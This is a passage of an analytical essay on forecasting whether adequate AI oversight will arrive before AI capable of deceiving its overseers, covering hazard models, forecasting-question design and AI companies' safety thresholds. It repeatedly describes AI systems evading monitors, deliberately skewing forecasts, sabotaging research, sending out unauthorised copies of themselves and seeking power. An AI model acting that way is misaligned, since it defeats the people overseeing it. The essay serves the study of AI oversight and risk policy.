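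In Gan's scenario, the regulator has promised to keep the hazard from time spent at or below 0.0492 a month and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, so safety research has to reduce it by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator's limit allows 30 months in total.

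Safety research can be somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but below 57% of the assumed productivity, 30 months aren't enough and no policy can keep both promises. At 57%, the lab would have to spend every month on safety research and would have no compute left to develop the model.

Gan therefore looks for a policy that works in practice. In this policy, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so research that would have used half of the lab's compute now needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The threshold rises from 57% mostly because the hazard from advancing doubles the total hazard at the last milestone, which requires one more halving.

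At that minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Full-speed development has a 75% chance even at the higher productivity originally assumed, where the policy's chance is 2%. The policy's drawback is that customers get no AI services for 30 months.

Both the 75% and the 8% rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and Gan says explicitly that they aren't estimates. In the project's worked example, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a strict safety regime has a 40% chance. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce 75% to 40%. The resulting figure of 2.9 months per halving is therefore an opinion about the value of delay, converted into different units.

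Gan cites lower risk estimates from other people: a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk and the ceiling and productivity stayed the same, the final model would need 3.6 halvings. These would take about ten and a half months, and 35% of the assumed productivity would be enough to pass the test. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which leaves the 57% unchanged.

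The practical policy also relies on early safety knowledge still working on much more advanced models. If half of that knowledge stops working by the end of the period, the policy needs higher productivity than assumed.

### Several labs with one shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same hazard model to three competing labs. Each lab improves its chance of commercial leadership by finishing earlier, but considers only a third of the hazard its speed creates. The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

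The racing figures are inputs, however, because Gan chose the strength of the commercial incentive to make the labs race at the assumed speed. No strength of incentive produces that speed if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12%. The model does produce the 6%, but this result requires labs to spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research. If the rule can delay development by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. When Gan instead assumes a full-speed risk of 25%, the unrestricted rule reduces it to 4%.

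The model is more informative about how labs respond to progress in safety. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 63%, provided the labs keep to their original speed. But the labs then find it worthwhile to go faster, so dangerous capability arrives sooner and the chance rises to 66%.

### What the models assume about dependence

In each model, the equations determine how oversight and capability move together, so choosing the equations takes the place of choosing a copula.

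| Model | Link between oversight and capability | What decides the outcome | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and uncooperative labour | Growth in AI labour drives both monitoring and opacity, and uncooperative labour weakens monitoring | Leakage and self-reproduction | Leakage only indirectly, from observed misbehaviour; self-reproduction no |
| Two research equations | AI capability powers research on both | Whether ε′ is above or below ε | Rough estimates for capability, none for oversight |
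| Hazard and safety knowledge | Both use the same compute, and labs respond to safety progress by speeding up | Productivity of safety research | No |

EleutherAI derives the leakage entry, 0.062, from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5%. It guesses that overseers notice half of the misbehaviour, and assumes that today's true rate is stable and that humans and AI leak equally. When it samples possible worlds, it lets leakage from AI labour range from 0.006 to 0.95.

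The exponents for capability are uncertain too. One estimate that Li and colleagues cite gives a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for λ/β, and runaway growth requires a ratio above 1. Even a precise figure for capability wouldn't be enough to predict the race's outcome, which depends on how capability compares with oversight.

EleutherAI also drew its seven parameters independently, apart from discarding worlds in which observability was changing implausibly fast. But evasion might tend to be easy in worlds where AI is hard to align. If so, the estimate that 35% of worlds end well could be too high or too low, for the same reason that two separate timelines don't determine the probability that one event comes before the other.

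The models also differ on whether slowing down helps. EleutherAI measures change per unit of AI growth, and time drops out of the ratio in Li and colleagues' equations, so in both, slowing everything equally changes only the dates. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows by the month, at a rate that doesn't depend on how advanced AI is or how much total compute exists, so extra months are valuable by assumption. Citing Gan's model as evidence for a pause, or EleutherAI's as evidence that the pace of AI growth doesn't matter, therefore mostly repeats the model's assumption about whether progress depends on time or on AI growth.

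### Whether such models are worth having

A serious objection is that the outputs look much more precise than the inputs. EleutherAI's 25% falls to 1.5% if only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months instead of every five, and developers still took as long as now to fix known misbehaviour, the fix rate of 1.27 per unit of AI growth would halve. With everything else unchanged, the equations would then lead to complete takeover, raising the figure to 100%. Random sampling doesn't cover this possibility, because every sampled world used the same fix rate and equations. Policymakers may still remember "75% or 8%" after they have forgotten where the numbers came from.

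The relationships between the quantities are more reliable than the specific values. Gan's feasibility sum applies to every policy, and a critic who disputes an input can replace it and quickly redo the arithmetic. Li and colleagues' result about exponents needs no calibration, and it shows that a company can't demonstrate that oversight will keep pace merely by reporting how much it spends on safety. EleutherAI's model can also be tested. If safety effort doesn't increase, observed misbehaviour should start to curve upwards as AI takes over more of the work, and researchers should find misbehaviour passing from one AI system to another.

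These models are more useful for deciding what to measure than for producing a probability. Forecasters could start with the disagreement about slowing down, because companies already have some of the data. From five of Anthropic's model cards, EleutherAI estimated that the score for a known kind of misbehaviour halves about every four months. If that halving time shortens as AI labour grows faster, safety work is speeding up with AI, as EleutherAI assumes. If it stays at four months, safety progress depends on elapsed time, and delay helps more than EleutherAI's model implies.

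## How should forecasters write and combine race questions?

Most people who want a probability for the race will ask forecasters rather than build a model, and the answer will depend heavily on how they word the question.

### What people have asked so far

A closely related question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Question 6509, is whether researchers will solve the "control problem" before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across a very wide range of tasks. A solution could align the AI's goals or control it in another way, such as by restricting its actions. In April 2022, forecasters gave solving the problem in time a 10% chance, according to *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a Metaculus contest.

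The 10% is an order probability for a race against AGI, but an AI might learn to mislead its overseers well before or well after it counts as general. The answer would also be "no" whether nobody ever solves the problem or researchers solve it after AGI but before superintelligence, which is AI that matches or beats the best humans at every task. The median forecast for the gap between AGI and superintelligence was about six months, so the second case could mean only a few months of exposure.

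The median forecast for AGI was 2037 in April 2022, but by July 2026 the median on Metaculus was November 2030. Anyone who accepted the earlier date without also expecting safety research to speed up should have lowered the 10% estimate.

A later series, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), has 33 questions. Forecasters gave one of them, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), an 11% chance in November 2025. Unless a question in the series says otherwise, forecasters should assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction, so the 11% doesn't cover worlds where it has. The question is also due to close on 1 January 2036, and five years will have passed by then only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. The July 2026 forecasts put the chance of that at roughly 50%.

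Metaculus forecasters have also predicted how a panel of alignment experts will answer a 2029 survey. In March 2025, they expected about 30% of the experts to call the available techniques sufficient (Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts…* (2025)). By June 2026, they expected about 20%. This is the expected share of experts who will say so, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the techniques will be sufficient.

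| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What it tells us about the race |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve the control problem before AGI | 10% (April 2022) | The order, with AGI in place of deceptive capability |
| AI is philosophically competent five years after AGI | 11% (November 2025) | One point on the size of a gap |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved alignment | 1% (June 2026) | One point on a timeline for announcements |
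| Share of alignment experts in 2029 who call the techniques sufficient | About 20% (June 2026) | Opinion about oversight on one date |

None of these forecasts covers the exposure period.

### Faults that recur

People often leave "solved" undefined, or define it by what someone says. The 1% in the table comes from Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment*. OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work, or have a working one without announcing it.

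The choice of judge can be a worse problem. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?* had a price of 35%. Its creator plans to settle it mainly by asking three leading AIs whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a safe plan. If AIs are capable of deception by then, their answers will be poor evidence.

Another common fault is to offer only "yes" and "no" when the deadline may pass before either event happens. In the record of 100 races, the right answer to "Will oversight come first?" is 30% if the organisers count the 20 undecided races as "no", but 37.5% if they void them. The Manifold market is void if there is no AGI by 2050, so its 35% is conditional on AGI arriving by then.

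People also infer the order of events from separate timelines. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters had a median of September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI, and expected superintelligence 28 months after that. Adding these gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before their median for the first general AI. It would be strange for superintelligence to come first, but the forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. If two independent waits have constant hazards and a median of one year each, the median total wait is about 2.4 years. Different people may also have answered each question.

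Conditional forecasts cause similar trouble. The 2022 essay estimated the chance of near or total human extinction from AI this century by multiplying three forecasts:

- 30% that a global catastrophe happens
- 20% that AI is the cause if one does
- 67% that an AI catastrophe kills nearly everyone

The product is 4%, which is right only if each forecast assumes everything before it in the chain. The essay also gives two estimates for November 2021, 3.4% and 2.6%, each from a different chain based on the site's forecasts.

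The same essay's 41% chance that superintelligence turns out badly already covers both the worlds where someone solves the control problem in time and the worlds where nobody does. Multiplying it by the 90% chance that nobody does would wrongly lower it to 37%. If everything went well in the solved worlds, the chance of a bad outcome in the unsolved ones would be 46%, and the overall chance would still be 41%.

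Two forecasting questions can seem to have the same conditions when they don't. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast was a 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their median survey forecast was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Dividing the first number by the second suggests a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. But the survey question didn't require AI to be the cause, and the tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

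A question can also condition on the outcome instead of its cause. One answer in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* describes a world where people delay AI long enough to solve alignment first. Its price was 3%, which is the chance of this explanation given a good outcome, not the chance that alignment comes first.

Finally, on some questions, forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting one of the outcomes. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 2% probability of "yes" on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). If humans were extinct, no forecaster would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would say 0%.

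### A set of questions for the race

A small set of questions can avoid most of these faults, though no single question can avoid them all, and forecasters can check that their answers across the set are consistent. The questions below use the example tests from the first section: planted flaws for oversight, and a fixed set of monitors for deceptive capability.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Order | By the end of 2030, which came first: oversight, deceptive capability, neither, or unclear? |
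| Timelines | What is the chance that each event has happened by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030? |
| Dependence | What is the chance that oversight has arrived by the end of 2030 if deceptive capability has arrived by then, and if it hasn't? |
| Capability level | When a model first completes half of a fixed set of month-long research tasks, will oversight be adequate? |
| Exposure | By the end of 2030, how many months will deceptive capability have existed without adequate oversight? |

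The question includes "unclear" as an answer because the tests may narrow the two dates only to overlapping intervals. Without that option, a panel would have to guess which came first or count the case as a win for one side.

Forecasters need to state whether the timelines are for actual arrival dates or for a world where the other event is held back. *AI risk microdynamics survey* includes a criticism of a question that left this out, about when researchers would have a test for misalignment. The critic expected such a test within days of anyone deploying an aligned superintelligence, and wanted the question to assume that AGI hadn't arrived. Otherwise, a forecast of an early test might only mean that the forecaster expects early AGI. The set above uses actual dates.

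The dependence question shows how one timeline depends on the other, which two separate timelines can't. Forecasters answered a similar question in Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI…* (2022). They put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if in the 2030s, and 16% if in the 2040s or 2050s. So they expected the world to be less prepared for AGI if it arrived early, which their AGI timeline alone could not have shown.

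Asking what will have happened when AI reaches a given capability level removes much of the uncertainty about the overall pace of research, which affects both events. For example, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, includes a question about whether the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's compute would send out unauthorised copies of itself. The list warns that forecasters may each imagine the scenario they find most typical, and so answer different questions. It is better to ask them to average over every way the world could reach that level, though this is harder.

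### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster begins with these timelines:

| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 4% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Deceptive capability | 20% | 45% | 52% | 55% |

The two events look almost equally likely by 2030. The forecaster is hopeful about oversight and, when asked which event comes first, gives 35% to oversight, 20% to deceptive capability, 35% to neither and 10% to unclear.

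These answers contradict the timelines. By the end of 2028, deceptive capability is 35 percentage points more likely to have arrived than the other milestone, so by the bounds for two separate timelines it must have at least a 35% chance of coming first. The forecaster gave it only 20%, or 30% if every unclear case is counted in its favor. Someone who checked only the 2030 figures, which are ten points apart, would have missed the problem.

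The forecaster should now change the answer with the weakest reasons behind it, which need not be the last one given, since the order of the questions is arbitrary. Here the forecaster keeps the timelines and changes the probabilities for which event comes first to 20% for oversight, 40% for deceptive capability, 30% for neither and 10% for unclear. The forecaster thinks that in the unclear cases both events will have happened, but too close together for the tests to show which came first.

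We can now find the dependence by counting. Out of 100 worlds, oversight arrives by the end of 2030 in 45. It comes first in 20 of these, the order is unclear in 10, and it comes after deceptive capability in 15. Deceptive capability arrives by the same date in 55 worlds. It comes first in 40 of these, the order is unclear in 10, and it comes after oversight in 5.

Oversight has therefore arrived in 30 of the 55 worlds with deceptive capability (55%), but in only 15 of the 45 without it (33%). A forecaster who doesn't believe this pattern has to change some other answer, and one who does should explain why in the published forecast. One reason might be that fast AI research would bring both events forward.

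The timelines also limit the exposure period. At any moment, the chance that only deceptive capability has arrived, minus the chance that only oversight has, equals the gap between the two timelines. Adding this up over the four years gives

average exposure − average lead = ∫ [F_D(t) − F_O(t)] dt,

where F_D and F_O are the two timelines, as before. The average lead is the time during which oversight exists and deceptive capability doesn't, averaged over all worlds. (This assumes that oversight stays adequate once it arrives.) If each timeline rises evenly within each year, the right-hand side is about ten months. A forecaster with these timelines can't expect less than ten months of exposure on average, however the two times depend on each other. Suppose the forecaster says 13 months. The average lead must then be three months.

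The capability-level answer has a limit too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model completes half of the month-long tasks by the end of 2028. Oversight has a 10% chance of arriving by then, so it can be in place in at most 20% of those early cases. The forecaster estimates 10% for the early cases and 40% for the later ones, which averages to 25%.

Other people may disagree about the dependence, so the forecaster should also report what the same timelines give under other assumptions:

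| Assumption about dependence | Oversight first by the end of 2030 | Deceptive capability first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own (10% unclear) | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Independence | 25% | 51% | 25% |
| None | 0% to 45% | 35% to 55% | 0% to 45% |

The independence row also assumes that every moment within a year is equally likely, and its figures are rounded. A reader who rejects the forecaster's view of dependence can still see from the timelines alone that deceptive capability has at least a 35% chance of coming first, and that oversight's chance could be as low as zero.

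### Combining several forecasters

Forecasting sites often publish the median answer, which works badly for a question with several outcomes. Suppose three forecasters each give 60% to a different one of three outcomes and 20% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%, while the averages add up to 100%.

The choice between median and mean can matter even for a yes-or-no question. As of October 2024, 149 people had answered Haifisch's question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* (An oracle is an AI that only answers questions.) Their median forecast was 77% and their mean was 70%.

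Averaging forecasters' whole sets of answers gives a coherent set if each forecaster's set is coherent and the average is taken over the underlying joint probabilities. Conditional probabilities can't simply be averaged, because forecasters disagree about how likely the condition is. Averaging can also make the times of the two events dependent, as uncertainty about compute does, even if each forecaster thinks they are independent. If one forecaster expects both events soon and another expects both late, then either event happening early is evidence that the first forecaster was right about the pace.

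Software can do most of these checks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems adapted for forecasting, which can answer precisely worded questions in minutes. An organiser could run the whole set of questions through several of these systems in many wordings and see which wordings produce contradictions. Relying on the systems for the forecast itself would be unwise, because one that can deceive its overseers could also deliberately skew its estimate of when such systems will arrive.

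### Who decides, and how to score

Public records won't show which event came first, so somebody has to judge. *AI safety forecasting questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that gives its best judgement on questions with no other source of answers. For a race, the organisers should choose the members before the forecasting starts and give them access to the test records and the models. Each member could publish a probability for each outcome, since a majority vote alone would hide how close the decision was.

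The panel should also judge twice, for example in 2031 and again in 2034, because by then newer audits of stored models may have found deception that the panel missed the first time. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?* went further by cancelling every answer for now and promising to settle the market again in 2060. The creator was honest about how little anyone can know today, but few people will work hard on a forecast for a reward 34 years away.

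Forecasters who expect a panel to make mistakes will adjust their forecasts accordingly. Suppose deceptive capability has a 40% chance of coming first, but the panel would notice only half the time. If the organisers score forecasts against the panel's verdict, the best answer is 20%. A reader who took that figure for the chance of the event would think it half as likely as it is. Organisers can avoid this by asking separately what the panel will record and what will really have happened, even though they can score only the first answer.

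A slightly different problem arises if the organisers cancel the scores whenever the outcome stays hidden. Let q be the forecaster's true probability for the bad event, and c the chance that the forecaster receives a score if it happens. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster always receives one. Even under a rule that normally rewards honesty, the report with the best expected score is then

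cq / (cq + 1 − q).

With q at 40% and c at one half, this is 25%. For extinction, c is zero, so the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. The 2% on Metaculus suggests that many people answer honestly anyway, but relying on that honesty would be risky if money were at stake.

The 2022 tournament tried another solution, reciprocal scoring, for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether that extends to forecasts decades ahead.

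Forecasters with high reciprocal scores thought extinction from AI was less likely. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38% by 2100, but the median in the top fifth by reciprocal score was 0.088%. For experts, the figures were 3% and 0.24%, though that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so these figures may not mean that better forecasters see less risk. In a race forecast, reciprocal scoring would also reward people for making the same mistake as most other participants, such as assuming independence.

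### Questions that settle sooner

Forecasters can also build a track record on related questions that resolve within a year or two. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 67% chance that some leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026, and the question resolved yes. This question is easy to score, but the result is weak evidence about which event will come first.

Organisers can find more useful questions by asking forecasters how much each possible answer would change their minds. Suppose the forecaster above sees a one-in-three chance that, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator will report a released model getting past a fixed set of monitors at least half the time. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the chance that deceptive capability comes first from 40% to 60%. Otherwise, they would lower it to 30%. The question is useful because either answer would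 change the forecast. It also provides another coherence check, because the two possible figures, weighted by their chances, must average 40%, as they do here.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study to find the questions whose answers would best indicate a later AI catastrophe. One question that experts found especially informative became the Manifold question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* It would resolve as "yes" if a system that cost at least $5 million to develop did something like take control of a bank account on its own, and developers then tried to disable or destroy it. The 2050 deadline is too late to provide a track record for this race, but organisers could ask the same question for each year.

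A record of this kind takes many questions. If events happen 70% of the time and a forecaster keeps saying 60%, the 10-point gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 85 independent questions. Questions about the same few AI companies are far from independent, so more would be needed. One-year questions could expose a forecaster who doesn't understand the pace of AI at all, but good results on them wouldn't prove that a forecaster understands how the two events depend on each other.

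### Do precise tests miss the point?

Critics could reasonably worry that questions this precise are less relevant. Forecasters care about whether people can trust AI, and a test that auditors can score today may measure something else by 2030. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet Metaculus's criteria for AGI wouldn't actually be AGI, though only seven people had traded.

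The 2022 essay gives the example of forecasts of the number of AI safety papers, which implied that the field would grow for some years and then slow down. The essay's explanation is that the vocabulary might change, so a count based on today's terms would miss later papers. It also notes that some safety research is never made public, and that papers aren't the same thing as progress.

Vague questions have the same problem, because people's idea of "solved" will also drift, and nobody will be able to tell by how much. With a fixed test, forecasters can estimate the drift directly, as the Manifold traders did. Suppose a forecaster gives oversight a 45% chance of passing the test by the end of 2030. If it passes, the forecaster sees a 60% chance that a panel in 2034 will agree that oversight was adequate by the end of 2030. If it doesn't pass, the forecaster puts that chance at 10%. The overall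 chance that the panel will call it adequate is then 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 10%, or about 33%. The 12-point gap between 45% and 33% shows how much the forecaster distrusts the test.

When organisers need to replace a test that has become too easy, they should keep the old question open beside the new one. Otherwise, a change of definition could look like a change in the race. For example, if auditors started planting subtler flaws in 2029, the forecast for oversight might drop by 20 points in a week without any bad news about oversight itself.

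## How should AI companies set and report targets in such a race?

AI companies can influence the race as well as forecast it, because they decide when to build the next model. A company that wants oversight to come first can set a date for reaching a safety goal, a condition such as taking no further step until a safeguard passes its test, or a limit on risk.

### What each commitment fixes

Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A target date gives researchers a deadline, but a company can meet it and still achieve adequate oversight only after its systems become capable of deception. In the ten imaginary races, a company aiming for adequate oversight by year 10 would succeed in eight, if deceptive systems didn't disturb the research. In two of those eight, deceptive capability would arrive before oversight, by five years in one race and eight in the other.

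A condition that every developer keeps enforces the order instead of forecasting it. If developers in those ten worlds refused to build anything capable of deception until oversight passed its test, oversight would come first in all ten races instead of six. In the four races that oversight would otherwise have lost, developers would have to wait 5, 8, 7 and 10 years. Those waits would double if holding models back also halved the pace of oversight research, because researchers had no advanced models to study. Nobody knows the length of the wait in advance, so developers could easily announce a condition that may be very hard to keep.

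It also works only as well as its tests, because the company has to recognise the dangerous step before taking it, and the safeguard has to work in real use as well as in the test.

A company can stay below a limit on risk however it chooses, for example by slowing down, switching to a safer design or monitoring its models more closely. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and the delay is again uncertain. Gan similarly compares two rules for regulators. A rule about how companies divide their compute fixes the development dates, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research is, whereas a ceiling on the hazard fixes the risk and lets the dates vary.

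### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is met if the company observes or expects the doubling of progress described earlier. Anthropic revised this threshold between its February and August 2026 risk reports, so readers can't directly compare the two verdicts. For deception, the August report relies on verbal judgements, such as "unlikely" for strong covert capabilities.

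The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two main capability levels. A model with "high" capability in a tracked area needed safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needed them during development. AI self-improvement was a tracked area, but hiding abilities from testers and undermining safeguards were only topics for further research, without such thresholds.

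OpenAI has paused work over a threshold at least once. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the company announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily also reports that eleven days later OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, this time because of the attack on Hugging Face, which had surprised officials.

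Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research, one for accelerating it and one for automating it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch sees a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing either one by late 2027. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also had levels for deception, based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. The first safeguard it proposed was automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For models that can reason in ways people can't monitor, it left further safeguards to future research. A company that makes its next step conditional on a safeguard nobody has invented could end up waiting indefinitely or dropping the condition.

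All these thresholds need a safety margin, because a model can cross one between tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It also planned early-warning tests that would leave a buffer before a model reached a threshold.

A buffer sized in months of progress lasts less time when progress speeds up. If a company tests every three months and needs another three months to prepare safeguards, its warning line should be at least six months of progress below the dangerous level. If progress then doubles in speed, a model that crosses the line just after one test could reach the dangerous level by the next, before anyone has started on the safeguards. At double speed, the six months covered by Anthropic's August report would contain a year of progress at the old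 pace. The report also warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and a sudden jump could make any buffer too small.

### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

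METR has a point. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that the true factor is above two is then 46%. If Anthropic had good reason to think the estimate was 0.2 too high, the chance would still be 22%. Few readers would take "not yet" to allow for a chance that high.

Three months later, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that Anthropic didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model while the filing is about the company's future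 research.

Acting on an expectation makes sense when safeguards take time to prepare. If they take six months, a company that waits until it observes the doubling will be six months late. To avoid this, the company has to forecast at least six months ahead. The forecast should include a date and a probability, since "we expect" could mean 51% or 95%.

The probability at which a company should start preparing for an event depends on how the harm of being caught unprepared compares with the burden of preparing. If the harm would be four times as great, the threshold is 25%. A company that waits until the event is more likely than not will often start too late. Companies should also say in advance what evidence would make them withdraw a forecast, and publish how their earlier forecasts turned out. This is especially important when a forecast appears in a document for investors, who may welcome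 news of faster research.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation against most of the evidence. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement. A company with secrets to protect could still give its dated forecasts to an outside evaluator and let the evaluator later publish how the forecasts scored.

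### Four ways to slow the frontier

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In response, the AI Futures Project tentatively proposed four options for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Option | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain |
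|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Frontier training stops | How long the pause has to last |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | The compute left for capabilities research | The risk, and how fast capabilities still grow |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | The lag before a new model can help build its successors | The pace and the risk |
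| Risk cap | 1% existential risk per company per month | The estimated risk | The delay, and whether the estimates are right |

Companies would have to publish all the research they do with the safety share of their compute, because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities would have to pay for the work and then share the results with its rivals. The project suggests starting the share at about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works. One drawback is that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it.

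The nine-month lag most directly affects the race between oversight and deception. It delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit themselves, and it gives overseers nine months to study each model before the company uses it for research. Its effect is larger if progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one.

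According to the project, a well-run risk cap would be the best option. Fixed compute shares would slow progress mostly at lower capability levels, where extra time is less valuable. Under a cap, a company could advance when it had a strong safety case, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it were ten times less efficient. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and regulators would use a weighted average of their estimates.

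The 1% figure comes from the example that Gan built on, in which a safety regime lowers the 75% risk of full-speed development to around 40%. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for the 18 months, their combined risk is about 42%. But the project also estimates that the US lead allows roughly a year of delay. Using that year would extend the period to 30 months and raise the combined risk to 60% at the same monthly rate. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly cap of just under 0.6% per company. A monthly cap therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, or a slower and supposedly safer path could carry more risk overall than a fast one.

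Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. According to the project, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### Rivals, hidden risks and self-assessment

A company that slows down alone can't stop the others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't pace development unless the whole industry does.

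One company's restraint can still change the odds. Suppose oversight has a hazard of 0.2 a year, and three companies each contribute 0.1 to the hazard of deceptive capability. If the two arrival times are independent, oversight has a 40% chance of coming first. If one company holds back on capabilities but continues its oversight research, the chance rises to 50%, and if two do, it rises to 67%. These gains disappear if the remaining companies speed up enough to bring the total hazard of deceptive capability back to 0.3.

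The same worry arises between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead, since a country that races with poor security could have its best models stolen.

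*Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The article objects that racing also endangers the winner. If that danger took 1.5 points off every payoff from racing, a country would do better to hold back if its rival held back (3 points instead of 2.5), but to race if its rival was certain to race. The article accepts that racing might be justified in the second case, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that countries can influence what their rivals do.

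Another objection is that nobody can set a limit on a risk they can't measure. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to be informative. It also mentions a gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months.

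When catastrophes are very rare, a clean record barely distinguishes a riskier company from a safer one. A company with a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 99% for a company with a 0.1% monthly risk.

One reply is to regulate things that auditors can count, such as compute shares and the age of models. When models saturate a test, companies can also treat the threshold as crossed until they have a harder test. Both approaches will sometimes slow harmless work. The think tank IFP warns against slowing AI lightly, but it supports some preparation now, partly because a later backlash could produce badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

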